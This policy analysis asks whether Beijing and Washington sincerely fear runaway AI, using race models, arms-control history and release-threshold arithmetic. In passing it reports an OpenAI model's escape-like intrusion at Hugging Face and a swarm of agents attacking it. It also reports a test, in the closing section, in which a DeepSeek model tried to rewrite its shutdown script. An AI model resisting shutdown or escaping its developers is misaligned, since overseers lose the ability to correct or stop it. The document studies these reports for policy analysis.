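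A government that considered runaway AI a fantasy would want all of these benefits too, so it might well have founded WAICO. Because a sincere government and an insincere one are about as likely to have done so, the founding barely changes the odds that Beijing is sincere. The absence of the United States fits this reading, since an organization designed mainly to stop a frontier model from escaping would need the country that builds the most capable ones. But Beijing can't make Washington join, and it raises human control of AI with Washington directly.

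WAICO could still be useful for safety. A contributor to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, suggested that it might encourage stricter safety testing of Chinese models as they spread abroad. If Beijing let WAICO test Chinese frontier models and delay a release when the results were bad, that sacrifice would be evidence that its concern about safety is sincere. The published outline of WAICO's mandate doesn't give it that power.

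### What a choice can reveal

Even where officials had a free choice, what they chose shows how they ranked their aims, not what they believed about the danger. A driver who speeds to the hospital with a badly injured passenger still believes that speeding can cause a crash.

Officials who allow a release could hold a wide range of views about its risk. Suppose they allow a release when its benefit is greater than the harm they fear multiplied by the probability they think the release adds. If the benefit is worth 10 and the harm would be 1,000, allowing the release means that they put the added probability below 1%. We can't tell from that whether they put it at zero or at 0.9%. If they value the benefit at 100, they could put the probability at 9% and still allow the release.

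Thompson's argument about tariffs has the same problem. Thompson wrote that AI policy revealed the administration's true beliefs, but then offered several other explanations, including that Trump hates to see the stock market fall. A president could believe in tariffs and still spare the industry that was holding up the market.

The leading skeptics also claim less than their argument seems to need. "China first, not safety first" is a ranking, which Colville applies to cases where safety and national development conflict. McGuire also gives a ranking, saying that fear of falling further behind drives Beijing's priorities more than fear of what non-state actors might do with dangerous models. The lower-ranked danger there is misuse rather than loss of control. Someone could accept both statements and still think that Xi sincerely worries about losing control of AI.

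### Two Cold War comparisons

In two arms control cases, historians later learned much more about what governments had been doing and thinking, and the two cases support opposite conclusions.

On April 10, 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Within about two years it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that concealed a huge expansion of its weapons program. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The West began to grasp the scale of the program only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

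The case supports the skeptics, because anyone who trusted the Soviet signature was badly wrong. But the secret program doesn't prove that Soviet officials were unafraid of biological weapons. They could have dreaded the weapons and cheated partly for that reason. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were running a secret program of their own.

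The nuclear arms race counts against the skeptics, because the American and Soviet governments feared nuclear war throughout it and kept building weapons for most of that time. The American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet one grew to roughly 40,000 by the mid-1980s. Someone judging only by those numbers could have missed the fear. President John F. Kennedy's secret recordings from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 show him and his advisers worrying about nuclear war in private, where there was no foreign audience to impress. Nine months after the crisis, McGuire notes, the two countries signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing. In 1987 they agreed to destroy an entire class of missiles, 2,692 in all, and to let each other's inspectors watch.

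A difference in Soviet sincerity can't easily explain why the two cases turned out so differently. In May 1972, about six weeks after signing the biological convention, the same Soviet leadership signed the first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defenses. It violated the biological convention on a vast scale but mostly kept to the nuclear treaties.

Verification was the clearest difference. The biological convention had no inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. American satellites could count missile silos, and the nuclear treaties forbade interfering with the satellites. In 1983 they found a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the missile-defense treaty, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. Moscow also had to hide Biopreparat because the program's existence violated the biological convention, whereas a nuclear arsenal deters an enemy only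 if the enemy knows about it.

The Chinese policies look more like the nuclear buildup. Companies publish open weights, Xi openly encourages them, and no specific Chinese promise forbids it. But any agreement to limit AI would look more like the biological convention, since outsiders can't easily see what a laboratory is training. McGuire thinks such an agreement would be impossible to verify. Finding an AI version of Biopreparat would help the skeptics most, for example a public pledge to test every frontier model for signs of escape and a secret order exempting the most important laboratories. None of the skeptics quoted here has produced evidence of anything like that.

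### What the skeptical view predicts

When the danger of losing control of AI is evident and precautions require little sacrifice, officials who are worried but put development or rivalry first can be expected to accept the precautions, while officials who have no such fear can be expected to refuse them.

Both conditions are necessary for the test to work. When precautions are demanding, every explanation predicts that governments will avoid many of them, and when the danger seems remote, even worried officials may wait. Easy precautions also make good publicity. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September, an idea Roose called "better than nothing", required little of either government and earned both leaders headlines, so an insincere government would have agreed to it too.

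The best test of official fear is therefore whether the government takes an easy precaution that few outsiders would notice. Chinese regulators could add tests for loss of control to the question banks that developers must already maintain, and collect the results confidentially. After the OpenAI model's intrusion at Hugging Face, they can hardly claim not to have seen the danger. Lee mentions reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, evaluates its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Unpublished tests don't improve a company's image, so they suggest real concern inside DeepSeek, but they aren't evidence of official concern unless officials asked for them.

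Skeptics should also expect any new limits Beijing places on AI models to protect political order, cybersecurity or valuable technology, and never just to prevent runaway systems. One early sign fits this prediction. When the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models, officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offense, according to Cheung and Wang. Skeptics would struggle to explain why Beijing would quietly block a model because it had evaded its developers' oversight in testing.

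## The view that concern is real but ranks below development

Officials can fear losing control of AI and still allow the release of powerful models, if they expect each release to do more good than harm. On this *development-first* view, growth and technological strength take priority over precaution until a danger passes some threshold. Xi's July warning and the publication of Kimi K3 ten days later would then be consistent with a single policy, and the publication would show only that officials thought the danger was still some way below the threshold.

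### Development and security in Chinese doctrine

The case is easiest to make for China, because Xi has been telling officials since 2014 how development and security are related. On April 15 of that year, at the first meeting of the party's Commission for National Security, he told them to pay close attention to both, calling development the foundation of security and security a precondition for development. The official English text, in Xi's *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), includes his reasoning that only a prosperous country can build a strong army and only a strong army can keep the country safe. If so, a precaution that slows growth also does some harm to security.

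Deng Xiaoping put development first in 1992 with the slogan "Development is the fixed principle", and the party organized itself around growth for three decades. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Integrating Development and Security, Consolidating a Protective Barrier Around the State* explains that Xi's formula was meant to raise security to the same rank, which took years. The 2016 five-year plan still called development the "first priority", and only the 2021 plan gave the pairing of development and security its own section.

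So "development-first" is an outsider's description of how Beijing behaves, not its official position. The doctrine is also broad. In 2014 Xi listed eleven kinds of security, from political and territorial to ecological and nuclear, and called political security the "fundamental task". The doctrine requires officials to weigh the dangers of AI against its benefits, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give the danger of a runaway system. Webster recognizes the 2014 formula in Xi's Shanghai speech, where openness came first and control second, and thinks Beijing hasn't yet decided how to strike the balance.

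### How the balance has moved

Most of the evidence that development takes priority in practice comes from the history of Chinese AI rules. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found a cycle, beginning in 2017, in which Chinese leaders favor growth when they believe their country is technologically weak and reassert control when they feel strong.

Chinese officials felt strong from 2020 to late 2022. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew 8.4% in 2021. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote new rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then made it clear that China had fallen behind. Economic growth that year was only 3.1%, and new American export controls threatened China's supply of chips.

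The CAC at first carried on as before, publishing draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 that would have required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs. Singer and Sheehan call that standard effectively impossible. Scholars proposed softer wording, and Baidu and other companies lobbied for it. The final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires developers only to take effective measures to "increase" those qualities in their training data. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final rules more tolerant of immature services and more encouraging of innovation than the draft.

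Article 3 of those rules commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", yet the revisions mostly favored development. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan explained the reasoning in the title of an analysis, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

ChatGPT had made AI look more powerful, and therefore potentially more dangerous, and Beijing responded by loosening its draft, as one would expect of officials who consider falling behind a danger in itself. But the rules in this history mainly covered what people could read and post. They show that Beijing will give up some control for growth, but they aren't evidence that it fears runaway AI. The 2023 rules don't apply to organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. That exemption makes sense in a rule about public information, but an AI system could escape while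 its developers are still testing it, as the OpenAI model did.

The Chinese reaction to American calls for a slowdown is better evidence of real concern. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, report that in June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies all said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered this, and Beijing issued no official response. Skeptics point out that the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering, but it did so only after Amodei combined the idea of a slowdown with a call for tighter export controls on China. Officials and state media mostly attacked what he had written about China.

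Sheehan and Zhuang also report that some influential members of China's AI policy community have privately expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in slowing down as one response. Most of that community is skeptical of slowing down. These private views do not commit the government to anything, but they make the official rebuke weaker evidence of indifference than it first appeared.

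### Why a follower might wait

Since Beijing could have stopped the open releases so far, Webster concludes that it judged their risks acceptable. He also asks why it would.

Officials allow open release partly because its benefits are large. It has put Chinese models into workflows around the world, which may bring business to Chinese cloud companies. It also attracts investors and talent to startups, and it undercuts the prices of American companies whose government is trying to hold China back. Officials may also think that a release adds little to the dangers China already faces. On cyberattacks, for example, Webster argues that China was already very vulnerable to American sabotage and espionage, so a better model in attackers' hands mostly changes the form of an existing problem.

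The rest of the answer depends on China being behind the United States. As Webster puts it, a "fast follower" can see trouble ahead and swerve. If the lag is about six months, which is a consensus in Silicon Valley rather than a measurement, Beijing could wait for a model to deceive its developers or resist shutdown in an American laboratory. It could then block the next Chinese release, or study the American response and allow the release with specific safeguards.

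Chinese companies seem to reason in a similar way. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. It is still a hypothesis that the government reasons this way. Webster based it on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts, and he quotes no official who makes the argument.

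### A threshold for release

The development-first view becomes easier to test with the rule from the previous section, under which officials allow a release when

benefit of the release > added probability of disaster × cost of the disaster

The rule can also show how the same officials would act as the danger changes. With the same illustrative values of 10 for the benefit and 1,000 for the harm from a disaster, the threshold is an added disaster probability of 1%. Officials would allow a release that adds 0.5%, because its expected harm is 5, but hold back one that adds 2%, because its expected harm is 20. Their concern about the disaster hasn't changed, since they count its harm as 1,000 in both cases.

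The level of concern still affects the threshold. Officials who put the harm at 10,000 would stop any release that added more than 0.1% to its probability, including the one the first group allowed. We can therefore infer officials' estimates of harm and probability from a release only in combination.

The rule also counts only the *added* probability of disaster. Suppose officials think the chance of disaster is 3% if they block a model and 3.5% if they allow it, because other developers create most of the danger. They could be badly frightened, since they face an expected loss of 30 even if they block the model. They would still allow the release, because blocking it would reduce the expected loss by 5 but forfeit benefits of 10.

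Officials who follow this rule will usually try safeguards before a ban. For the release that adds 2%, blocking is worth 0 and allowing it unchanged is worth 10 − 20, or −10. If safeguards would reduce the benefit by 3 and cut the added probability to 0.5%, allowing the safer version would be worth 10 − 3 − 5, or 2, making it the best of the three options. Webster likewise expects Beijing to restrict open releases only when risks it can't mitigate outweigh the benefits.

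### The American version puts leadership first

In Washington, leadership over rivals outranks precaution. Three of Trump's senior advisers signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which describes a "race to achieve global dominance" that the United States must win. The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Three principles apply to all of them. AI policy should benefit American workers, AI systems should be free of ideological bias, and, "finally", the country should prevent misuse and theft of its technology and monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks".

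The order inside the first pillar is similar. Removing red tape comes first, and research on understanding and controlling AI systems comes tenth of fifteen. A place on a list is weak evidence of priority, but the advisers also said the overall goal was to achieve "the President's vision of global AI dominance".

Someone who worries about AI could still put development first if leading made the risks easier to manage, and American officials have offered two reasons to think it does. One is early warning. In the plan's section on testing frontier models, the US government says the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. The other is bargaining power. In June 2026 Bessent said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", as Seth reported. Trump also put development first in September. According to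 a November report on ChinaTechNews.com, he agreed with Xi on an alert system for AI incidents but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Early warning works much better for misuse than for loss of control. Washington can test an American model for hacking ability, learn from it what a Chinese model will be able to do in a few months, and strengthen its defenses in the meantime. The plan's passage on previews is about dangers of misuse, namely cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and security vulnerabilities. But if an AI system escapes its developers' control, the leading country will probably be the first to face it, so it will have nobody else's experience to learn from.

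A lead could also help prevent loss of control by giving American developers time to slow down without being overtaken. Amodei wrote in September that the size of the American lead would limit how much the country could slow down. The Action Plan doesn't say when, if ever, the government would use the lead for that purpose. The plan is good evidence that the administration put leadership first, but much weaker evidence that it was worried about losing control of AI. Bessent's November speech is better evidence of that worry.

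### Whether an unstated threshold can explain anything

Neither government has said publicly how dangerous a model would have to be before officials blocked its release. Critics could therefore object that the development-first view can be used to justify anything Beijing or Washington allows, because a defender can always reply that the danger hasn't reached the threshold yet. Webster himself finds it hard to say what new capability would change Beijing's sense of how vulnerable it is.

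The view can be tested even though the threshold is unknown. It implies that policy would tighten if models became more dangerous and the benefits of releasing them stayed the same. The view would be wrong if Beijing blocked one model and then allowed a more dangerous one that offered no greater benefit.

Officials should also take inexpensive precautions when the danger is well below the threshold for blocking a release. Suppose a test for signs that a model might escape control costs 1 and would halve the added probability of a disaster that costs 1,000. The test is worth requiring whenever the release adds more than 0.2 percentage points to the probability of disaster. Failing to require the test can therefore reveal more about officials' beliefs than allowing the release does. Allowing the release shows only that they put the added probability below 1%, but if they understand this reasoning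 and still don't require the test, they must think it is below 0.2%.

China has no such requirement, although it does require detailed tests for political content. This is a bigger problem for the development-first view than the open releases are. Defenders can answer that officials think today's models add almost no risk of a runaway system. That position is coherent, but it limits the concern to future models. Defenders can also answer that rules are coming, since in September 2025 TC260 began recruiting organizations to draft a standard for grading AI risks, but this answer gets weaker with each year that passes without a required test.

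### Whether a warning would come in time

If a government waits for a warning before it acts, and the company has already published the model's weights, officials can only stop the next model. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) stresses that officials could easily misjudge a model, because reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities don't yet exist, and that if they let a dangerous one be released openly, it would spread worldwide.

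The follower argument can be partly defended, because Beijing is counting on a warning from an American model before a Chinese model of similar ability comes out. If the warning comes in time, there will be no comparable Chinese model to recall. This defense depends on whether a danger is likely to appear in the time between the two releases.

Suppose there is a 4% chance that a new generation of models has a dangerous flaw, and that publishing a flawed model leads to disaster half the time. Without any warning of a flaw, a release therefore adds a 2% chance of disaster. Suppose also that half of all such flaws become known within three months of the first American model that has them, and half of the rest within the next three months. Beijing blocks the Chinese release whenever a flaw is known. As before, the benefit of a release is about 10 and the harm from a disaster is 1,000.

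| Chinese lag behind American models | Chance that a flaw comes to light in time | Added probability of disaster | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 75% | 0.5% | 5 | Release |
| 3 months | 50% | 1% | 10 | About even |
| 1 month | 21% | 1.6% | 16 | Hold back |
| None | 0% | 2% | 20 | Hold back |

Waiting for a warning makes an otherwise too dangerous release acceptable when the lag is six months but not when it is one month, even though the models are no more dangerous and officials are no less concerned with the shorter lag.

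The table rests on two assumptions that favor Beijing. The first is that American and Chinese models have the same flaws. But a Chinese developer might introduce a flaw of its own, or other people might create one by modifying the published weights, and Beijing would get no warning of either from American models. The second is that Beijing hears about American problems promptly, but American companies may keep laboratory incidents secret. The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed on could help Beijing learn of them sooner, so China has a practical reason to want the channel as long as it trails the United States.

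Beijing also can't copy every American response, because a developer can't restrict access to a model once it has published the weights. When Anthropic found that its Mythos model was unusually good at discovering security vulnerabilities, it restricted the model to organizations it trusted, Webster notes, and later released a less capable version to the public.

The lag may already be shrinking. The Wire China reports that within a day of its unveiling in July 2026, Kimi K3 replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for one kind of coding. That is a narrow skill, and a month later Webster was still citing a general lag of about six months. But under the follower argument, Beijing has a reason to be relaxed only while China is behind, and Chinese policy aims to catch up.

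Officials could replace the lost warning time by delaying releases. If a Chinese model is only one month behind and its developer holds it back for another five, Beijing gets the same six months to watch American models. Suppose the delay cuts the benefit of the release from 10 to 7. The expected harm falls from 16 to 5, so the release becomes worth making. More testing before release could serve part of the same purpose.

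If officials put development first but also fear losing control of AI, they should become more cautious as Chinese models catch up. The export controls that Beijing has proposed for AI technology might be an early sign of this, although they could equally be meant to keep valuable technology at home. If Chinese models do catch up and companies keep publishing them just as quickly, with no new tests, defenders of this view would have to say that officials consider the danger tiny, and their view would then differ little from the skeptics'.

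## The view that rivalry drives behavior whatever leaders believe

A government that feared losing control of AI might still develop it as fast as one without that fear, if it expected its rival to go ahead regardless. If Beijing and Washington each expect this of the other, their behavior shows a lot about their rivalry but very little about whether they fear losing control of AI.

On the strongest version of this view, a government would be certain to race whether it was frightened or unconcerned. Even if a frightened government had only a 90% chance of racing, and an unconcerned one were still certain to, seeing a government race would lower the probability that its fear is sincere from 50% to just 47%.

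### The security dilemma

The argument predates modern AI. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described a problem that arises because no world government can enforce promises between states. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain once needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so Germany had reason to worry whatever the British intended. Similarly, a country might build computing capacity to find weaknesses in its own software, and its rival would notice that the same machines could find weaknesses in the rival's.

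Leaders make this problem worse when they assume that everyone knows their intentions are peaceful, because they then take a rival's objections as proof that the rival is aggressive. When a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson in 1949 whether the NATO treaty threatened anyone but aggressors, Acheson said that any country that felt targeted should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Leaders could make a similar mistake with AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants.

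The security dilemma applies most clearly when both states would be content if neither gained on the other. States aren't always content with that, and Jervis warned against assuming they are. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as if his grievances were limited, with disastrous results.

The dilemma also depends on how much a state would suffer if it held back and its rival didn't. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. Jervis's example is the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet bomb would make catastrophe almost certain. People who agree about how terrible a weapon is can still disagree about whether their country can safely wait.

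### A race in which every team knows the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

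A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*, a number between 0 and 1. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bessent implied something close to this when he said nothing else would matter if China won.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses:

safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

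Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of a success that it values half as much as its own, which is worth the same to it. The second team gains nothing by lowering its safety to win, so the leader has no need to lower its own further. But the chance of disaster is still 60%, and it rises to 80% if the lead shrinks to 0.1.

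Every team in this model understands the danger and considers no outcome worse than disaster, yet they all cut safety. A team that didn't believe in the danger would choose a safety level of 0, so the only visible sign of fear is a level above 0. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, a frightened leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, which an outsider could easily mistake for indifference. If the lead is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.5, which is clearly distinguishable from indifference. An outsider can therefore learn much more about a leader's beliefs when its lead is large.

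The model assumes that the winner takes everything, that each team chooses only once, and that all teams feel the same enmity. It also assumes that every gain in safety reduces capability by an equal amount, which isn't true of all precautions. Even the most hostile team would accept a test that delayed nobody, because the test would improve its own chance of success. Rivalry therefore doesn't explain well why Beijing hasn't required tests for loss of control, unless those tests would slow Chinese developers substantially.

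### Why fear alone does not end a race

A simpler game shows what fear can and can't change. Two governments each choose to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are illustrative payoffs to one government, and its rival's payoffs are the same.

| What the rival does | Payoff for holding back | Payoff for racing, without fear | Payoff for racing, with fear of disaster |
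|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Races | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Without fear of losing control of AI, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing is worth 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both governments therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

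Fear of disaster lowers the value of racing. A government now does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back (3 against 2.5), but it still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race (1.5 against 1). Mutual restraint is now stable, meaning that neither side would gain by abandoning it alone. Mutual racing is stable too, even though both governments are frightened and would be twice as well off if both stopped. This is a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit.

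With these payoffs, a frightened government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. A promise of restraint would not be credible on its own, because even a government that intends to race gets 2.5 instead of 1.5 if it persuades its rival to hold back.

The rival's beliefs matter as well. A government that doesn't fear disaster will race whatever happens, so a frightened government that knows this will race too. When Trump called the danger a hoax, he gave Beijing a reason to race even if Xi is afraid.

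Jervis suggested two kinds of assurance that could help. Inspections give warning if the other side cheats, and splitting a large bargain into small steps limits how much either side can lose at once. Both reduce the harm to a side that holds back alone. If the payoff for holding back alone rose from 1 to 1.3, a frightened government would need only a 29% chance that its rival would hold back in order to do so itself.

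The table assumes that each side takes the other's choice as given, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Suppose both governments are frightened and Beijing chooses only after seeing what Washington does. Beijing then matches Washington's choice, so Washington gets 3 if it holds back and 1.5 if it races. Washington should therefore hold back, provided that it is confident Beijing is frightened and that each side can see what the other is doing.

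Great enough fear could end the race without any assurance that the rival would stop too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the table's game with fear. When the risk is high, only restraint is stable. So the claim that rivalry drives behavior whatever leaders believe is too strong, because leaders who thought the risk was very high would stop racing.

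When firms show restraint in this model, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits, while the firm that is behind races until it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. If they do, China's speed while it is behind would reveal little about its fears, and American speed would reveal more about American fears.

The two race models give conflicting results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities usually makes disaster more likely, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The main difference is that teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up. American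 and Chinese developers make new choices with every model, which supports the case for openness about capabilities.

Some experimental evidence also supports this view. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate reward but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices could come from an opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind, not just from attitudes to risk. But each participant's risk affected only that participant, whereas an AI system that escaped control could harm both countries.

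### How participants made the argument in September 2026

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026) was a frightened competitor's attempt to get out of the race. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of development, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, which is the kind of assurance that cooperation in a stag hunt requires.

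He still wanted the United States to keep its lead. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk".

Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In a longer statement, he wrote that the benefits of slowing down outweighed the drawbacks and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Kanchwala, *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*). "American competitive pressure" could mean competition among American companies or pressure on America to stay ahead of China. The statement answers Amodei's worry about Chinese companies only if he meant the second.

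Trump replied from Ireland on September 13 that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also said winning would help address the risks, and that critics were bringing up "things that won't happen". Even a president who feared AI could race to keep the lead, but only an unconcerned one could justify racing by dismissing the dangers. We can't tell from Trump's policy alone which reason mattered more.

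Trump also said the United States was "leading by a lot", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). If he is right, both Jervis's argument and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues imply that Washington has more room for caution.

His slogan also leaves out the possibility that both countries slow down. Jervis found the same omission in a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo favored building one, based on a comparison of what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways, but it left out the case in which neither did.

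House Speaker Mike Johnson is a better example of someone who is worried but still wants to race. According to Superville and Tang, he told interviewers that AI needed "some guardrails" so that it "doesn't run away", but that the United States must not lose its edge over China.

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that China and the United States both want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also stressed AI's value in global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". But Trump's adviser David Sacks replied to Amodei and the others that their companies were setting the pace and could slow down by themselves.

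Two AI companies have slowed down to some extent. ABC News reported that Altman scaled back OpenAI's AI development in September, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had delayed training. These are companies rather than governments, and neither stopped, but their decisions make it harder to argue that fear cannot affect what a competitor does.

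### Why a racing state would help its rival

The United States has approved sales of advanced chips to China, and China has let its companies give their best models away. A state that was simply racing to build the most capable AI would do neither. Anyone who says that rivalry explains everything has to account for why each government helps the other.

Rivalry explains open weights more easily, because China is behind. Releasing a model that trails the American frontier by six months gives the leading American developers little they don't already have. It also takes customers from them and spreads Chinese technology abroad, so market share is a good reason for a follower to give its models away.

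That reason weakens as China catches up, and a Chinese government that cared only about rivalry should then stop its developers from publishing their best weights. A government that feared losing control of AI might do the same, but it would also test and restrict models that never left their developers' computers, while a government that cared only about rivalry would let developers use unpublished models freely inside China.

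The chip sales are harder to explain. Washington may want the leverage it would gain if China came to depend on American chips. But Beijing is wary of that dependence, and Jervis pointed out that governments often resist economic ties because they fear becoming dependent. Cutting off sales also wouldn't take away the models that China had already trained.

Revenue from chip sales helps the seller in a race only if the money adds more to the seller's capability than the chips add to the buyer's. If the chips add 5 to Chinese capability and the proceeds add 2 to American capability, the American lead shrinks by 3. In the race model, a smaller lead also means less safety, unless trade reduces enmity in the same proportion. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology to build trust, but the conditions of the American licensing rule give no sign that trust was the purpose.

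Market share is the best of the three explanations. Each chip that Nvidia sells in China may be a sale that Huawei loses, so the sales could help the United States win a contest over who supplies the world's AI hardware. But losing sales is much less dangerous than letting a rival gain control of a decisive technology. If this smaller danger raised the value of holding back alone from 1 to 1.6, a frightened government would do better to hold back even if its rival raced, because racing too would be worth only 1.5. Defenders of the rivalry view therefore can't argue both that the contest is mild enough to justify selling chips to China and that it is so dangerous that no frightened government could slow down.

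Proponents of this view could reply that Washington sells only chips less powerful than its best, and so competes for the Chinese market while keeping its lead in capability. That is coherent, but it implies that American officials think they can give up some of their lead. They could have done so to give developers more time for safety work, and rivalry alone doesn't explain why they chose to sell chips instead.

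## Chinese open-weight releases: was a known danger accepted?

Chinese officials accepted a known danger only if a released model was seriously dangerous, they had reason to know it at the time, and they could have stopped the release. They could have stopped it, as Webster argued, so the three views disagree about the other two conditions. Skeptics think officials never believed in the danger of losing control of AI. The development-first view is that officials thought the danger was too small to justify a ban. The rivalry view is that they may have thought it serious but allowed the releases because American developers would continue anyway.

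### The models and what testers found

Webster's argument covers three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the world's largest open model in July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily (2026).

The usual estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about six months is for the leading open models as a group. Some Chinese founders think the gap is wider. In January 2026 Z.ai cofounder Tang Jie said the gap may not have narrowed at all, and in May DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that a shortage of compute put China two years behind, as Cheung and Wang report. The lag also varies by skill. Kimi K3 led a leaderboard for one kind of coding, but a joint US–UK government evaluation of recent Chinese models, which Webster cites, rated them significantly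 behind the best American models in offensive cyber capabilities. That result matters more here than the coding score, because an AI system would probably need hacking skills to escape its developers and stay free.

The same evaluation found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack computer systems or develop *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. This evidence about misuse matters less for an open model than for a closed one, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. An official deciding whether to allow publication should care more about what the model can do, and the evaluators' finding on that was fairly reassuring.

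The best evidence on loss of control came later. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, to assess its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on November 25, according to Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. In one test, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that it did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The 40% figure is more relevant to open weights, because the guardrails are filters that run on the company's own servers and people who download the weights don't get them.

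Resisting shutdown is part of what loss of control means, but this result falls short of showing a runaway system. The model tried to change the script in a staged test, and a script that a model can edit is a much weaker safeguard than an operator who can cut off the servers. A model might also rewrite the script just to finish its task, without any aim to survive.

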